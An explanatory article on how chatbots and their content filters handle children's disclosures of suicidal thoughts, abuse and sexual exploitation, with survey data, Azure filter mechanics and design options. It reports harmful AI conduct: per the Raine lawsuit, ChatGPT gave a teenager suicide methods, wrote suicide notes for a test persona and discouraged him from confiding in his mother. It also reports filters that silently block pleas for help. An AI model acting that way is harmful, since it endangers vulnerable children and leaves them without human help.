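# When blocking a message abandons a young user who was asking for help

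## What do children tell chatbots, and what can a chatbot do in reply?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a conversation is likely to continue. Children encounter general assistants, homework helpers on school accounts, chatbots inside social media apps, and companion chatbots, which companies build for personal conversation and relationships rather than tasks.

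A child may tell a chatbot that she wants to die, that someone at home hits her, or that a man she met online keeps asking for pictures. Messages like these, which reveal distress, abuse or danger directly or through hints, are called disclosures. Many products scan for disclosures and end the conversation when they detect one. This is usually meant to protect the child, but it can cut off a child who is asking for help. The importance of this problem depends first on how many children confide in chatbots.

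### How many young people confide in chatbots

*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a study by Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group for children's online safety, found that two thirds of the children surveyed had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for the study in March 2026. The minimum age on most popular chatbots is 13, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). In the United Kingdom, eight in ten children use chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), research by Ofcom, the country's communications regulator.

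Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for emotional reasons range from about 3% to nearly 60%, and much of that variation probably comes from how the question is worded. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in the autumn of 2025, and 12% said they had used a chatbot to get "emotional support or advice". McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 a broader question that November, which was whether they had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That wording includes ordinary bad days, and 19.2% said yes. A similar survey a year earlier had found 13.1%, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*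 (2026).

The 19.2% average does not represent 13-year-olds, however, because older respondents raise it. The odds of such use were about 3.7 times as high among those aged 18 to 21 as among those aged 12 to 14. Nonresponse could also have skewed the figure, since RAND invited 1,727 people and 1,009 answered, as AJMC (2026) reported.

In a Common Sense Media survey, 37% of the children who used AI had discussed their "feelings or personal problems" with AI of any kind, or a little under a third of all children surveyed. Among AI users aged 9 to 12, the share was 29%. The highest figure comes from the Jed Foundation (2026), a US suicide prevention charity, which surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. But that could include a student who played a word game with a chatbot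 to forget a bad day, and all the students came from schools enrolled in the charity's programmes.

At the low end, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support. Use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Many teenagers might not call it "mental health support" when they tell a chatbot about a row with a friend.

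Probably between one in eight and one in three teenagers in the United States have talked to a chatbot about an emotional matter. None of the wordings above mentions abuse, and a child who says she has discussed "personal problems" may mean a maths test or a violent stepfather, so these figures don't show how many have disclosed danger.

Most children would rather talk to a person. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% of respondents chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would start with the chatbot, compared with 2% of the happiest. In the Jed Foundation's research, students who used AI when in distress also reported more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led that research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use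 worsens mental health or whether students already in distress turn to AI. The design of a reply depends little on which is true, because in either case a disproportionate number of the children who write to a chatbot when upset are at risk.

### Why they tell a machine

Many of these young people had nobody else to tell, or believed they didn't. In a study by the research company Surgo Health, 65% of the young people who used generative AI for their mental health said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in, according to the Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*. Those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times more likely to have used AI for this. The group who had used it was small, at most about 160 people, some of them adults. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth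 Turn to AI for Mental Health* reported a full sample of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, and about 12% of those with mental health struggles had used AI for support, according to the Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026).

Some of the same young people told Surgo Health that talking to AI felt easier than talking to people in their lives and spared them from burdening others. This fits the psychologist Jennifer Lockman's explanation in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people who are seriously thinking about suicide tend to believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them.

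The time of day also matters. In UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, two clinical psychologists and a child psychiatrist describe a hypothetical girl who lies awake at 2 a.m., does not want to wake her parents, and types that she is too stressed to sleep. They call this pattern very common, a judgement based on practice rather than a count of messages by time of day. Still, it is hard to think of another free source of conversation that a teenager can reach at that hour without an appointment.

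The numbers give more support to privacy as an explanation. Of the young people who told McBain and colleagues that they used chatbots for mental health advice, 63% had not mentioned it to anyone. Their chats are not fully private, because companies may store them, train models on them or have staff review them. Most children seem to know some of this, since 71% of Common Sense Media's respondents correctly said that a chatbot might use what they type to improve the AI. Perhaps they want privacy from parents, teachers and friends, and don't mind a distant company having their chats.

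Fear of consequences is harder to measure. A child who tells a teacher about violence at home may set off a call to her parents, a visit from social workers or a beating, and she cannot take back what she said. Telling a chatbot may seem like a way to say it without setting off any of these. The closest testimony is in *How AI Disrupts the Teen Mental Health Field* by Nicholas Christ (2026), who mentors teenagers through an app, mostly by text. Some of them live in unsafe or unsupportive households, and Christ finds the format convenient for teenagers in uncertain circumstances. Texting is also silent, so someone she fears in the next room won't overhear.

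### What they disclose

*Suicidal thoughts* range from a passing wish not to be alive to a settled intention with a plan. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. The figure covers all ages, so it doesn't show how many are children. Teenagers certainly raise the subject in other text services. Christ mentors young people through one such service, and some of them have asked for approval to take their own lives.

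*Self-harm* means deliberately injuring one's own body. Some people who self-harm also have suicidal thoughts, but many do not want to die. If a chatbot treats every mention of self-harm as a suicide emergency, a child may feel that nobody has understood her.

With *abuse at home*, the danger comes from somebody else, so a sensible reply is different. A suicidal teenager usually benefits from telling a parent, but a child whose parent is violent may be worse off if that parent finds out what she wrote.

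*Sexual exploitation* covers cases in which someone gets sexual acts or images from a child by pressure, deceit or payment, often online. Children do talk about it when they have someone to tell. *Top 5 platforms and apps linked to online child sexual abuse* (2026), published by the British children's charity NSPCC, ranks the platforms that children named when they spoke about online sexual abuse to counsellors at the charity's helpline, Childline. A victim has to use sexual words to describe what happened, and a filter against sexual content may treat the description much like a request for pornography.

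Some children give only *indirect hints*. A pupil asks what happens to a family after a teacher makes a report, or says for the third night running that she cannot sleep. Either message is harmless by itself, and its meaning comes from the pattern or from what she leaves out. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect cues, including ones that emerge over time. A program that scores each message separately is unlikely to catch such cues.

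### A message on a Saturday night

In a hypothetical case, a 13-year-old tells her school's homework chatbot at 10 p.m. on a Saturday that an adult at home is hurting her and that she does not want to be alive.

She may have chosen a homework tool because her school device is the only one her family does not check. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of the children used AI on a school computer or tablet. Her message contains two disclosures, and the usual advice for one of them, to tell a parent, could be dangerous for the other. She doesn't say who the adult is, whether that person is in the house now, whether she is injured, or whether she has thought about how she might end her life. The school is shut until Monday. If she lives in Britain, an adult who heard about the message that night would have to go to the police or another service, because the NSPCC Helpline takes calls only from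 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays.

### What the chatbot can do

The possible replies differ mainly in how much they involve another person. The replies below go from least to most involvement.

A hard filter is a rule that stops a message whenever a program scores it above a set limit. A *silent block* occurs when such a filter halts the exchange without explaining why, offering a route to help, or alerting anyone. The girl might see an error notice or an empty reply. She cannot tell whether the software broke or she said something wrong.

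In a *block with an explanation*, the filter still stops the message, but the child sees a notice giving the reason, for instance that the homework tool cannot discuss this subject. She learns that the problem isn't technical, but not where else she can get help.

In a *refusal with a referral*, the chatbot itself declines to continue on the subject and advises the young user to contact a person or service outside the chat, such as a crisis line. Some young people follow this advice. The Irish messaging helpline spunout.ie has seen a rise in young people referred by chatbots, and says they arrive in greater distress and take longer to calm (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). It is unclear whether the chatbots made them worse or simply referred the most serious cases.

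In a *continued conversation with a referral*, the chatbot gives the same contact details and keeps talking. It might ask the girl whether she is safe right now and help her think of an adult outside the home she could call. Clinicians disagree about whether this is wise. The three who wrote for UMass Chan Medical School say that chatbots often offer a crisis line and then let a worrying conversation continue without a hard stop. They consider this a flaw because safeguards tend to weaken as a chat gets longer.

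Many children receive no referral. Of those who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to get mental health support. The share was 48% among those who often or sometimes felt lonely. A missing referral isn't always a failure, since not every chat about a quarrel calls for a crisis line, but the figure for lonely children is low enough to cause concern.

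Unlike the replies so far, an *alert to an adult* doesn't rely on the girl to make contact. It is a form of escalation, which means passing a concern to a human who can act, such as a parent, a reviewer at the company or a member of school staff. An alert can accompany any other reply, and a filter that blocks her message but notifies her school is no longer a silent block. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, works in a similar way. If the system detects a serious risk, it notifies a person the user has named, so it only helps users who have named someone. When an adult producer at NPR opened a new account to test it, the app never mentioned the feature during sign-up. Whether an alert helps the 13-year-old depends on who receives it and whether that person looks at their phone on a Saturday night.

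In a *warm handoff*, the first helper stays until the next one has taken over and knows the situation. Here the chatbot would keep the conversation open while a trained person joined, and would pass on what the girl had already written so that she did not have to repeat it. Hopelab, a US organisation that works on young people's mental health, wants standards that require immediate referrals suited to the user's location and warm handoffs to licensed counsellors. It also points out that there is no standard protocol yet for how an AI system should respond when a teenager expresses suicidal thoughts, so the reply the girl gets on Saturday night depends on which product her school bought.

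## Why do products block these messages, and how does the block work?

A company that sells a homework chatbot has good reasons to stop the girl's message before a language model can answer it. The model writes a new reply each time, no human reads it before she does, and in tests some replies to users presented as children have been dangerous.

### The case for blocking

In research published in August 2025, staff at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about alcohol, drugs, dieting and self-injury. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes more than three hours of these exchanges, which the Associated Press reviewed. ChatGPT usually gave a warning, and often a crisis line, but then supplied detailed plans tailored to the supposed child. For one invented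 girl, it wrote suicide notes to her parents, siblings and friends. The group repeated its questions on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous.

No real child took part, and the researchers chose questions to test the safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often an actual 13-year-old gets such an answer. The choice of questions does less to explain the follow-up information that ChatGPT gave without being asked nearly half the time. Imran Ahmed, who runs the group, considers a chatbot more insidious than a search engine because it can write a new plan, or a new suicide note, for one particular child, while a search engine finds pages that already exist.

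Three weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also said that some harmful replies got through because an automatic check underestimated how serious they were, and that it was adjusting the thresholds so the check would trigger when it should.

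A hard filter is attractive against this background because, if it scores each message separately, it works the same way on the two-hundredth message as on the first.

Common Sense Media made the broadest criticism in November 2025, in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, an assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. When testers said plainly, in a single message, that they were thinking about suicide, the chatbots generally expressed concern, gave crisis contacts and encouraged them to talk to a trusted adult. In longer conversations, the chatbots missed warning signs that built up over several messages, and ChatGPT advised one tester on hiding self-harm marks. Common Sense Media judged all four unsafe for teenagers' mental health support. It told companies either to build proper escalation, follow-up and live crisis intervention, or to disable this use for teenagers.

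A small homework company has no crisis staff, so it can afford only the second option. The filter is also fast. Microsoft, whose filter many such companies could use, says it adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it checks a conversation.

Common Sense Media adds that a teenager who feels supported by a chatbot may wait longer before telling a parent or doctor. This supports blocking only if children whose messages are blocked then tell a person, and the assessment did not test whether they do.

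OpenAI has changed ChatGPT considerably since then. In October 2025, it reported that it had worked with mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress better, and that it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Replies that fell short of OpenAI's own standard dropped by 65 to 80%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the update, and OpenAI expected 95% reliability in longer conversations. In OpenAI's published tests, where higher scores are better, the model's score after the change rose from 0.874 to 0.933 on messages about suicidal or self-harming intent, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on other mental health emergencies. OpenAI cautions that the error rates in these tests do not represent average traffic. In May 2026, it introduced "safety summaries", which carry information about risk through a conversation and into later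 ones, to address the weakness it had admitted the previous August.

Outside testers have been less impressed. OpenAI announced a version called ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026 rated the product "Unacceptable Risk". The product still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse in the new teen mode. A company deciding today whether to let a model answer a suicidal 13-year-old can expect a better reply to one clear statement than it could in early 2025, but it still has little outside evidence that the model will stay safe through a long conversation.

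### Four places where the message can stop

Suppose the girl's homework tool runs on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for supplying language models to other companies. The homework company, called the developer, writes the app that the girl sees. The app sends her words to Microsoft's computers and brings back a reply. A school's web filter might stop her Saturday night message before it leaves her device, but if it doesn't, the message can still be stopped in four places.

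The user's message first goes to an *input classifier*, a program that scores text for categories such as self-harm or sexual content. The classifier does not write anything, so it cannot ask her what she means. If the score reaches the limit, the hard filter stops the message and the language model never receives it, even if the model would have answered her kindly.

If the message gets through, the *language model* writes a reply that depends partly on its training. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help, which in the UK means the crisis charity Samaritans. The reply also depends on the developer's instructions. A model told to discuss only schoolwork may decline to discuss the subject and offer to return to the lesson.

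An *output classifier* then scores the reply. This layer serves the purpose of blocking most directly, because it can catch a suicide note or a starvation diet before a child reads it. But it can also block a good answer, since a sympathetic reply to the girl has to mention the violence and suicide she wrote about. Many apps display a reply piece by piece as the model produces it, and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that this continues until the filter detects something above the limit. The girl could see a kind sentence stop halfway. If the app checks the whole reply before showing it, she normally sees none of it when it is blocked. OpenAI also runs an output check on ChatGPT and applies it more strictly to minors, so a child may run into blocks that an adult would not.

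The last layer applies to the account rather than a single message. In August 2025, OpenAI described a small team of people who review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others. They can ban the user, and OpenAI may tell the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it wanted to respect users' privacy. On Azure, Microsoft watches for patterns of use that might break its terms, but its customer is the homework company, and the process is not designed to find a frightened pupil and help her.

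### What the score measures

Microsoft's classifiers check text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate its severity in each category as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft, the default threshold is medium, so the filter blocks text rated medium or high in any category, whether the user or the model wrote it.

"Severity" here describes the text, not how much danger the writer is in. A matter-of-fact message from a child with a settled plan could score lower than a furious insult from a classmate who doesn't mean it. Microsoft's definitions for self-harm, with the methods left out, are roughly as follows.

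| Severity | What the self-harm definition includes | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Statistics, education, medical information, first aid | Goes through |
| Low | Personal experiences related to self-harm, including looking for professional help | Goes through |
| Medium | Wishes, fantasies or personal experiences about self-harm or suicide; asking for or giving self-harm instructions; bullying someone towards self-harm | Blocked |
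| High | Methods of suicide; praise of suicide | Blocked |

Microsoft clearly meant to let some pleas for help through. Its example of low severity is a bereaved person who has thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. But "personal experiences" appear at both low and medium severity, and a wish to die belongs at medium. The girl's statement that she does not want to be alive could plausibly be rated low or medium, and the default threshold falls between those two levels.

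The medium level also groups together people who need different responses, such as a user who wishes she were dead, one who wants instructions, and one who is telling a classmate to hurt himself. The filter receives the same category and level for all three, so it treats them the same way. A score for topic and severity therefore can't separate a plea for help from a request for harmful content. Finer categories would help somewhat. OpenAI's published tests, for example, list self-harm intent separately from self-harm instructions, but a child may express intent and ask for instructions in the same sentence.

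The part of her message about being hurt at home would probably pass, because Microsoft's definition of low-severity violence includes personal experiences of violence if the writer has no violent intent. But the self-harm score alone would block the whole message, including her report of abuse.

Microsoft explains in its instructions to developers that, for these four categories, the filter examines only the user's latest message. As a result, the filter stays consistent in long conversations but misses hints that add up only over several messages.

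Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and it warns that quality may vary in other languages. If a child in a British school writes about home in Polish or Urdu, the message goes through a filter that Microsoft has not tested in that language.

Developers can change the threshold, but Microsoft's guidance makes it easy to move it the wrong way. The "low" setting blocks the most messages, because it blocks everything of low severity or above. The "high" setting blocks only the most severe material. Yet Microsoft labels the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive", and repeats these labels in its guide to severity levels. A developer who trusted the labels and wanted to be gentler with distressed pupils would choose "low", and the filter would then block even the bereaved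 person asking for advice.

### What the child sees

When the filter stops a user's message, Azure sends the app an error with the number 400 and the code "content_filter". On the web, 400 is the standard code for a request treated as faulty. Microsoft's documented advice for this error is to modify the prompt and try again. That is reasonable for a programmer testing an app, but not for a 13-year-old who has just written that someone is hurting her, because she has nothing to correct.

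Azure sends this error to the app, and the developer decides what appears on the girl's screen. Microsoft tells developers to plan for this case but lets them decide how. If the developer wrote no special handling, the app treats the block like any other error and might show a blank reply or a notice that something went wrong. A sample program published by Microsoft prints the text of the error, a notice that the prompt triggered "Azure OpenAI's content management policy". A developer who copied that sample into a homework tool would show the girl those words. They include no helpline, and the code alerts nobody, so she would get no more help than from a silent block.

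Some developers try to explain the block to users but find it awkward to do. In *Handling Azure OpenAI content filter errors per node*, a question on the support forum of Kore.ai, a platform for building chatbots, a developer wants to tell users that the safety filter blocked their request and that they should rephrase it. The app's general error handler would have sent the same notice after unrelated faults, so a child could read that her words were unsafe when something else in the software had failed. Even when the notice is accurate, "please rephrase" suggests to a child who has disclosed abuse that the problem was how she put it.

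If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, Azure lets the request through unfiltered and attaches a note for the developer. The girl might send the same message twice and get a thoughtful answer on Friday and an error on Saturday, with no way of knowing why.

### When a child describes sexual abuse

A child who describes sexual abuse faces a stricter rule than an adult who describes the same thing. Microsoft's low level for sexual content includes personal experiences of trauma with some graphic detail, so an adult survivor's account can pass under the default settings. The high level includes child abuse, grooming and any "explicit or potential reference to underage sex". If a 13-year-old explains what a man did to her, her age alone can move the account from low to high.

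The rule is broad for good reason. People who want sexual material about children have an incentive to hint at it, and a narrower rule would let the hints through. Such material is also illegal in many countries, and no company wants its model to continue it. But victims and offenders mention many of the same things, such as a child's age, a relative, a body part, or a request for pictures. Microsoft's example for the high level opens with someone recalling childhood abuse, then becomes an offender's confession. A classifier trained on such examples may give a lot of weight to the part that a victim would also write.

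Even at its loosest ordinary setting, the sexual filter would still block the child's message, because that setting blocks high-severity text. Developers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off. Microsoft says that only "managed customers" may apply for full control and that it is not currently possible to become one.

Microsoft has not published figures for how often its filter blocks messages in which children describe abuse they have suffered. The filter's definitions make such blocks likely, but classifiers do not always apply their definitions accurately, so it could block more or fewer of these messages than the definitions call for.

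### Reports from people who build support tools

The best available evidence on what happens in practice comes from individual complaints that developers and clinicians have posted on public forums. They describe blocks in settings where talk of abuse and suicide is routine, often after someone had already loosened the filter. Nobody has verified these reports, people whose filters work well rarely post about it, and all the writers are adults working on professional tools. For these reasons, the reports can't show how common the problem is.

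In *Azure OpenAI*, Müller (2025) reported that the system blocked ordinary clinical notes from a transcription service he was developing for psychologists and psychiatrists in Switzerland, including notes that a patient had *denied* suicidal thoughts. By Microsoft's own definitions, such medical text should count as safe. A moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that the system cannot inherently tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent, which leads to false positives (harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags). A system that misreads these notes is probably at least as likely to misread a teenager's muddled account of a bad night.

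Two other reports concern people much like the girl. *How do teams handle Azure OpenAI content filters for contextual sensitive content* (B.B, 2026) describes a tool B.B was building to summarise meetings between support workers and their clients, including victims of crime. The filter stopped summaries when a client mentioned past abuse, assault or self-harm, even though B.B had already set it to block as little as the ordinary settings allow, which is consistent with the point about thresholds above. *Building chatbot that needs to respond to user messages that are censored*, posted by ziqizhang on OpenAI's forum, describes a counselling chatbot for people who had suffered harassment at work or university. When the developers tested it with a simulated user who talked about self-harm, OpenAI's system treated the message as a breach of its usage policy.

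Users of consumer products make similar complaints. In *Usage Policy Content Violation*, foreverlaur, a psychiatric provider who paid for ChatGPT, wrote that it had flagged their intake notes for months, probably because many of them dealt with trauma, and would not generate anything from them. Sending feedback had not helped. In *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case* (2025), a developer had trouble with the filter while generating SOAP notes, a standard format for medical records, even with the self-harm setting at its lowest level of blocking.

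The most telling case may be a medical assistant that was meant to detect signs of self-harm and then call another program to deal with them. Elhanafy (2025), who was building it, reported in *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service* that the assistant sometimes did not follow this instruction and that its runs sometimes ended unfinished. According to the reply on the forum, the filter caused the unfinished runs. If so, a message showing that someone was at risk could stop the software meant to respond to it.

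### Using the same signal to send help

When a filter classifies a message as self-harm, it has identified, however crudely, a user who may need help. An error message wastes that information, which a developer can use in at least three ways.

The simplest option is to catch the error. Azure's response identifies the category that caused the block, so the app can check for it and show a notice that a person wrote in advance. If the category is self-harm, the girl would read that the homework tool can't talk about this, that she has done nothing wrong by writing it, and that a named service is open now. Her message still never reaches the model. This requires little code and no approval from Microsoft.

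A developer can also *check the message first*, before it reaches the assistant. The answer that Elhanafy accepted recommends using a separate classifier for this. Safe messages continue as usual. If the classifier detects self-harm, the app skips the model, calls a tool that notifies support staff, shows the user a supportive message and keeps a record for later review. Elhanafy did not report how well it worked. In principle, it is the better design for a school because it brings in a human and doesn't wait for a failure before acting.

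The third approach is to *let the message in and check the reply*. Developers can set separate thresholds for what the user writes and what the model produces. They can also ask Azure for annotations, which report a text's category and severity even at levels the filter no longer blocks. A developer could raise the self-harm threshold for incoming messages to high, keep the default for replies, and use the annotations to add a helpline or alert someone. The girl would then get an actual conversation. But the model would also receive medium-severity requests for instructions, and the developer would depend on it to respond well throughout a long exchange. Common Sense Media's tests are a reason to be wary of that in a product with no clinical staff.

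For an ordinary homework tool, one of the first two approaches is probably right. The evidence for blocking concerns what language models write to children. Both approaches keep the model out of the conversation as completely as an error would, so that evidence is no reason to leave the child with a blank screen.

Deciding how to respond to sexual content is harder, because a victim's message may get the same score as one from a teenager looking for pornography. Developers can write one fixed notice for both, explaining that the tool doesn't discuss sexual subjects, that a child whom someone has touched, threatened or pressured for pictures is not to blame, and that Childline will listen. The teenager who wanted pornography loses a few seconds reading it. Alerting an adult after every such score would be much riskier, because false alarms are common when real disclosures are rare, and because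 the adult might be the person the child is writing about.

The developer also has to decide who receives the notification. The tool in the forum answer "notifies support", but a homework company's support team may have nobody trained to read a child's account of abuse, and perhaps nobody working at all on a Saturday night.

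## Which failures are on record?

The best-known deaths linked to chatbots involve too little intervention. ChatGPT kept talking to people who had written that they wanted to die, and nobody who could have helped them found out in time. The evidence of harm from blocking is more scattered and comes mostly from studies of users whom a chatbot refused, complaints by developers, such as those on Microsoft's forum, and web filters in schools. None of the cases below is a verified instance of a chatbot blocking a real child's disclosure.

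Such a case would be hard to find even if it happened often. In the two deaths described below, relatives and friends learned what had happened from months of saved conversation. A silent block leaves one message and perhaps an error notice, which a parent might later mistake for a software fault. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that blocking is harmless, but anyone who argues that it does harm has to rely on indirect evidence.

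### Two apps miss a report of sexual abuse

In 2018, the BBC technology reporter Geoff White tested two mental health chatbot apps, Woebot and Wysa. A case study in *2.3.1 Safety*, part of an online report on technology in mental health care, includes some of the exchanges. White wrote to Woebot as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot replied that it was sorry, but that the message also showed how much the child cared about connection, which it called "really kind of beautiful". When White added that the child was scared, the app suggested rewriting the negative thought to make it more balanced.

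Rewriting negative thoughts is a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice when their fears are exaggerated. It can help a child who is sure she will fail an exam. But an abused child's thoughts about the abuse are accurate, and an app that asks her to rewrite them implies that the problem is how she sees things.

White then softened the message to say that the 12-year-old was worried about being pressured into sex. Woebot's reply mentioned a "magic dial" for adjusting anxiety. Neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help, and both missed signs of eating disorders and drug use. The tests also cast doubt on a claim that human moderators would hear about dangerous situations. England's Children's Commissioner, an official who speaks up for children's interests, said the apps were not "fit for purpose" for young people. Mental Health Today's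 *Are chatbots really the answer for young people's mental health* reported that the Commissioner expected the apps to recognise such messages and flag them for a human to act on.

No real child was involved, and one reporter's test isn't enough to estimate how many children received such replies. But it shows that ordinary trials may miss this kind of failure. An NHS trust in north-east London was recommending Wysa for children's mental health at the time and had reportedly tested it with staff and young people. Volunteers testing an app are unlikely to type that someone is abusing them, so a school or health service has to test that message deliberately. The trust promised further testing after the BBC's report.

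Woebot's makers updated their software and added a check that users were over 18. Touchkin, the company behind Wysa, also promised an update, but it defended offering the app to teenagers by saying that Wysa would not increase the risk of self-harm even when it misread a message. That standard is too low for a disclosure of abuse, because a harmless reply can still leave the child living with the abuser and no one else aware of the abuse.

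The technology has changed a lot since 2018, and a current language model is unlikely to miss such a plain statement, but not all mental health apps have caught up. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* describes a May 2026 assessment in which Wysa received an "unacceptable" risk rating for teenagers. Apps that involved licensed professionals did better. Common Sense Media (2026) assessed only the version of Wysa that anyone can download, not the separate version for children and young people that Wysa supplies to schools and health boards, mostly in the UK. Wysa's rating therefore doesn't show whether a British school's version has the same faults.

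### Hundreds of flagged messages and no alert

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. This account comes mainly from the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's law firm, Edelson PC. OpenAI disputes its allegations, although the complaint quotes many of the messages directly.

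By late autumn, Adam was telling ChatGPT that he felt lonely, anxious and unable to feel sadness, and that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. In March 2025, he described suicide attempts and wrote more than once that he meant to die that night. According to the complaint, ChatGPT responded by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation. In other exchanges, it gave him detailed information about methods.

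The lawyers say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with above 50% confidence and 23 with above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT did refuse other requests and once declined to make Adam a picture of a famous person because of its content policy.

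It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI could have seen these flags at the time. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* shows that the scores were already in the original lawsuit, and the family had no power to demand OpenAI's internal records before suing. Their lawyers may have obtained the scores by running Adam's saved chats through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to developers. In that case, the scores show what OpenAI's classifier could detect, but not whether its staff or systems had flagged the messages at the time.

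Even on that narrower reading, detection wasn't the main obstacle. An alert set to trigger only above 90% confidence could have notified someone 23 times. Before choosing that setting, a company would need to know how many false alarms it would cause across all of ChatGPT's users, which the complaint does not show. The last photograph Adam sent, on the morning he died, showed preparations for suicide, but according to the lawyers it scored 0% for self-harm, so no threshold would have caught it. A person who had read the previous month's messages would have understood it immediately.

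To quantify the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI has admitted, the lawyers also cite test results OpenAI published in August 2025 for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In a category covering self-harm instructions, the model scored 100% when each test was a single question and 73.5% when the questions came within a longer conversation.

Nobody outside the chat received a warning, and ChatGPT's features for alerting a parent or trusted contact came later. Adam seems to have wanted someone to notice. He told ChatGPT that he had tried to let his mother see a sign of what he had done, and that she had said nothing. Later, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone really saw him. After he described a difficult talk with his mother, it told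 him it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to her.

#### Whether a refusal would have helped

The Raine family's lawyers argue that OpenAI abandoned a safer rule. From July 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, according to the complaint, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The lawyers say OpenAI made these changes to keep people using the product.

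The old rule probably would not have ended most of Adam's conversations. The guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts, which covers a request for methods much more clearly than a boy's statement that he feels nothing. The lawyers' description of flat refusals until May 2024 also conflicts with OpenAI's account of how it had trained its models to respond since early 2023. There are reasons other than engagement to drop a rule that gives a suicidal person only the reply "I can't answer that."

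In their lawsuit, Adam's family seeks a partial return to blocking. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up, and they also want age verification and parental controls. A rule limited to methods would still let a teenager talk about wanting to die, and it would have withheld the most dangerous replies Adam allegedly received.

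By itself, though, a block would not have alerted his parents. Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers say a reasonable system would have responded to the evidence it had by suggesting help, alerting the appropriate authorities and ending the discussion. On the facts they allege, the alert is probably the most important step, because Adam could have started a new chat after a block but could not have undone a call to his family.

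#### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

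The family's own complaint supports part of this. It quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and acknowledges that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested getting help. That history makes it harder to say what caused his death. It does less to defend the product's design, because when a user has ignored dozens of referrals, the next one will probably fail too. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT gave Adam the same kind of advice more than 100 times without anybody checking whether he had taken it.

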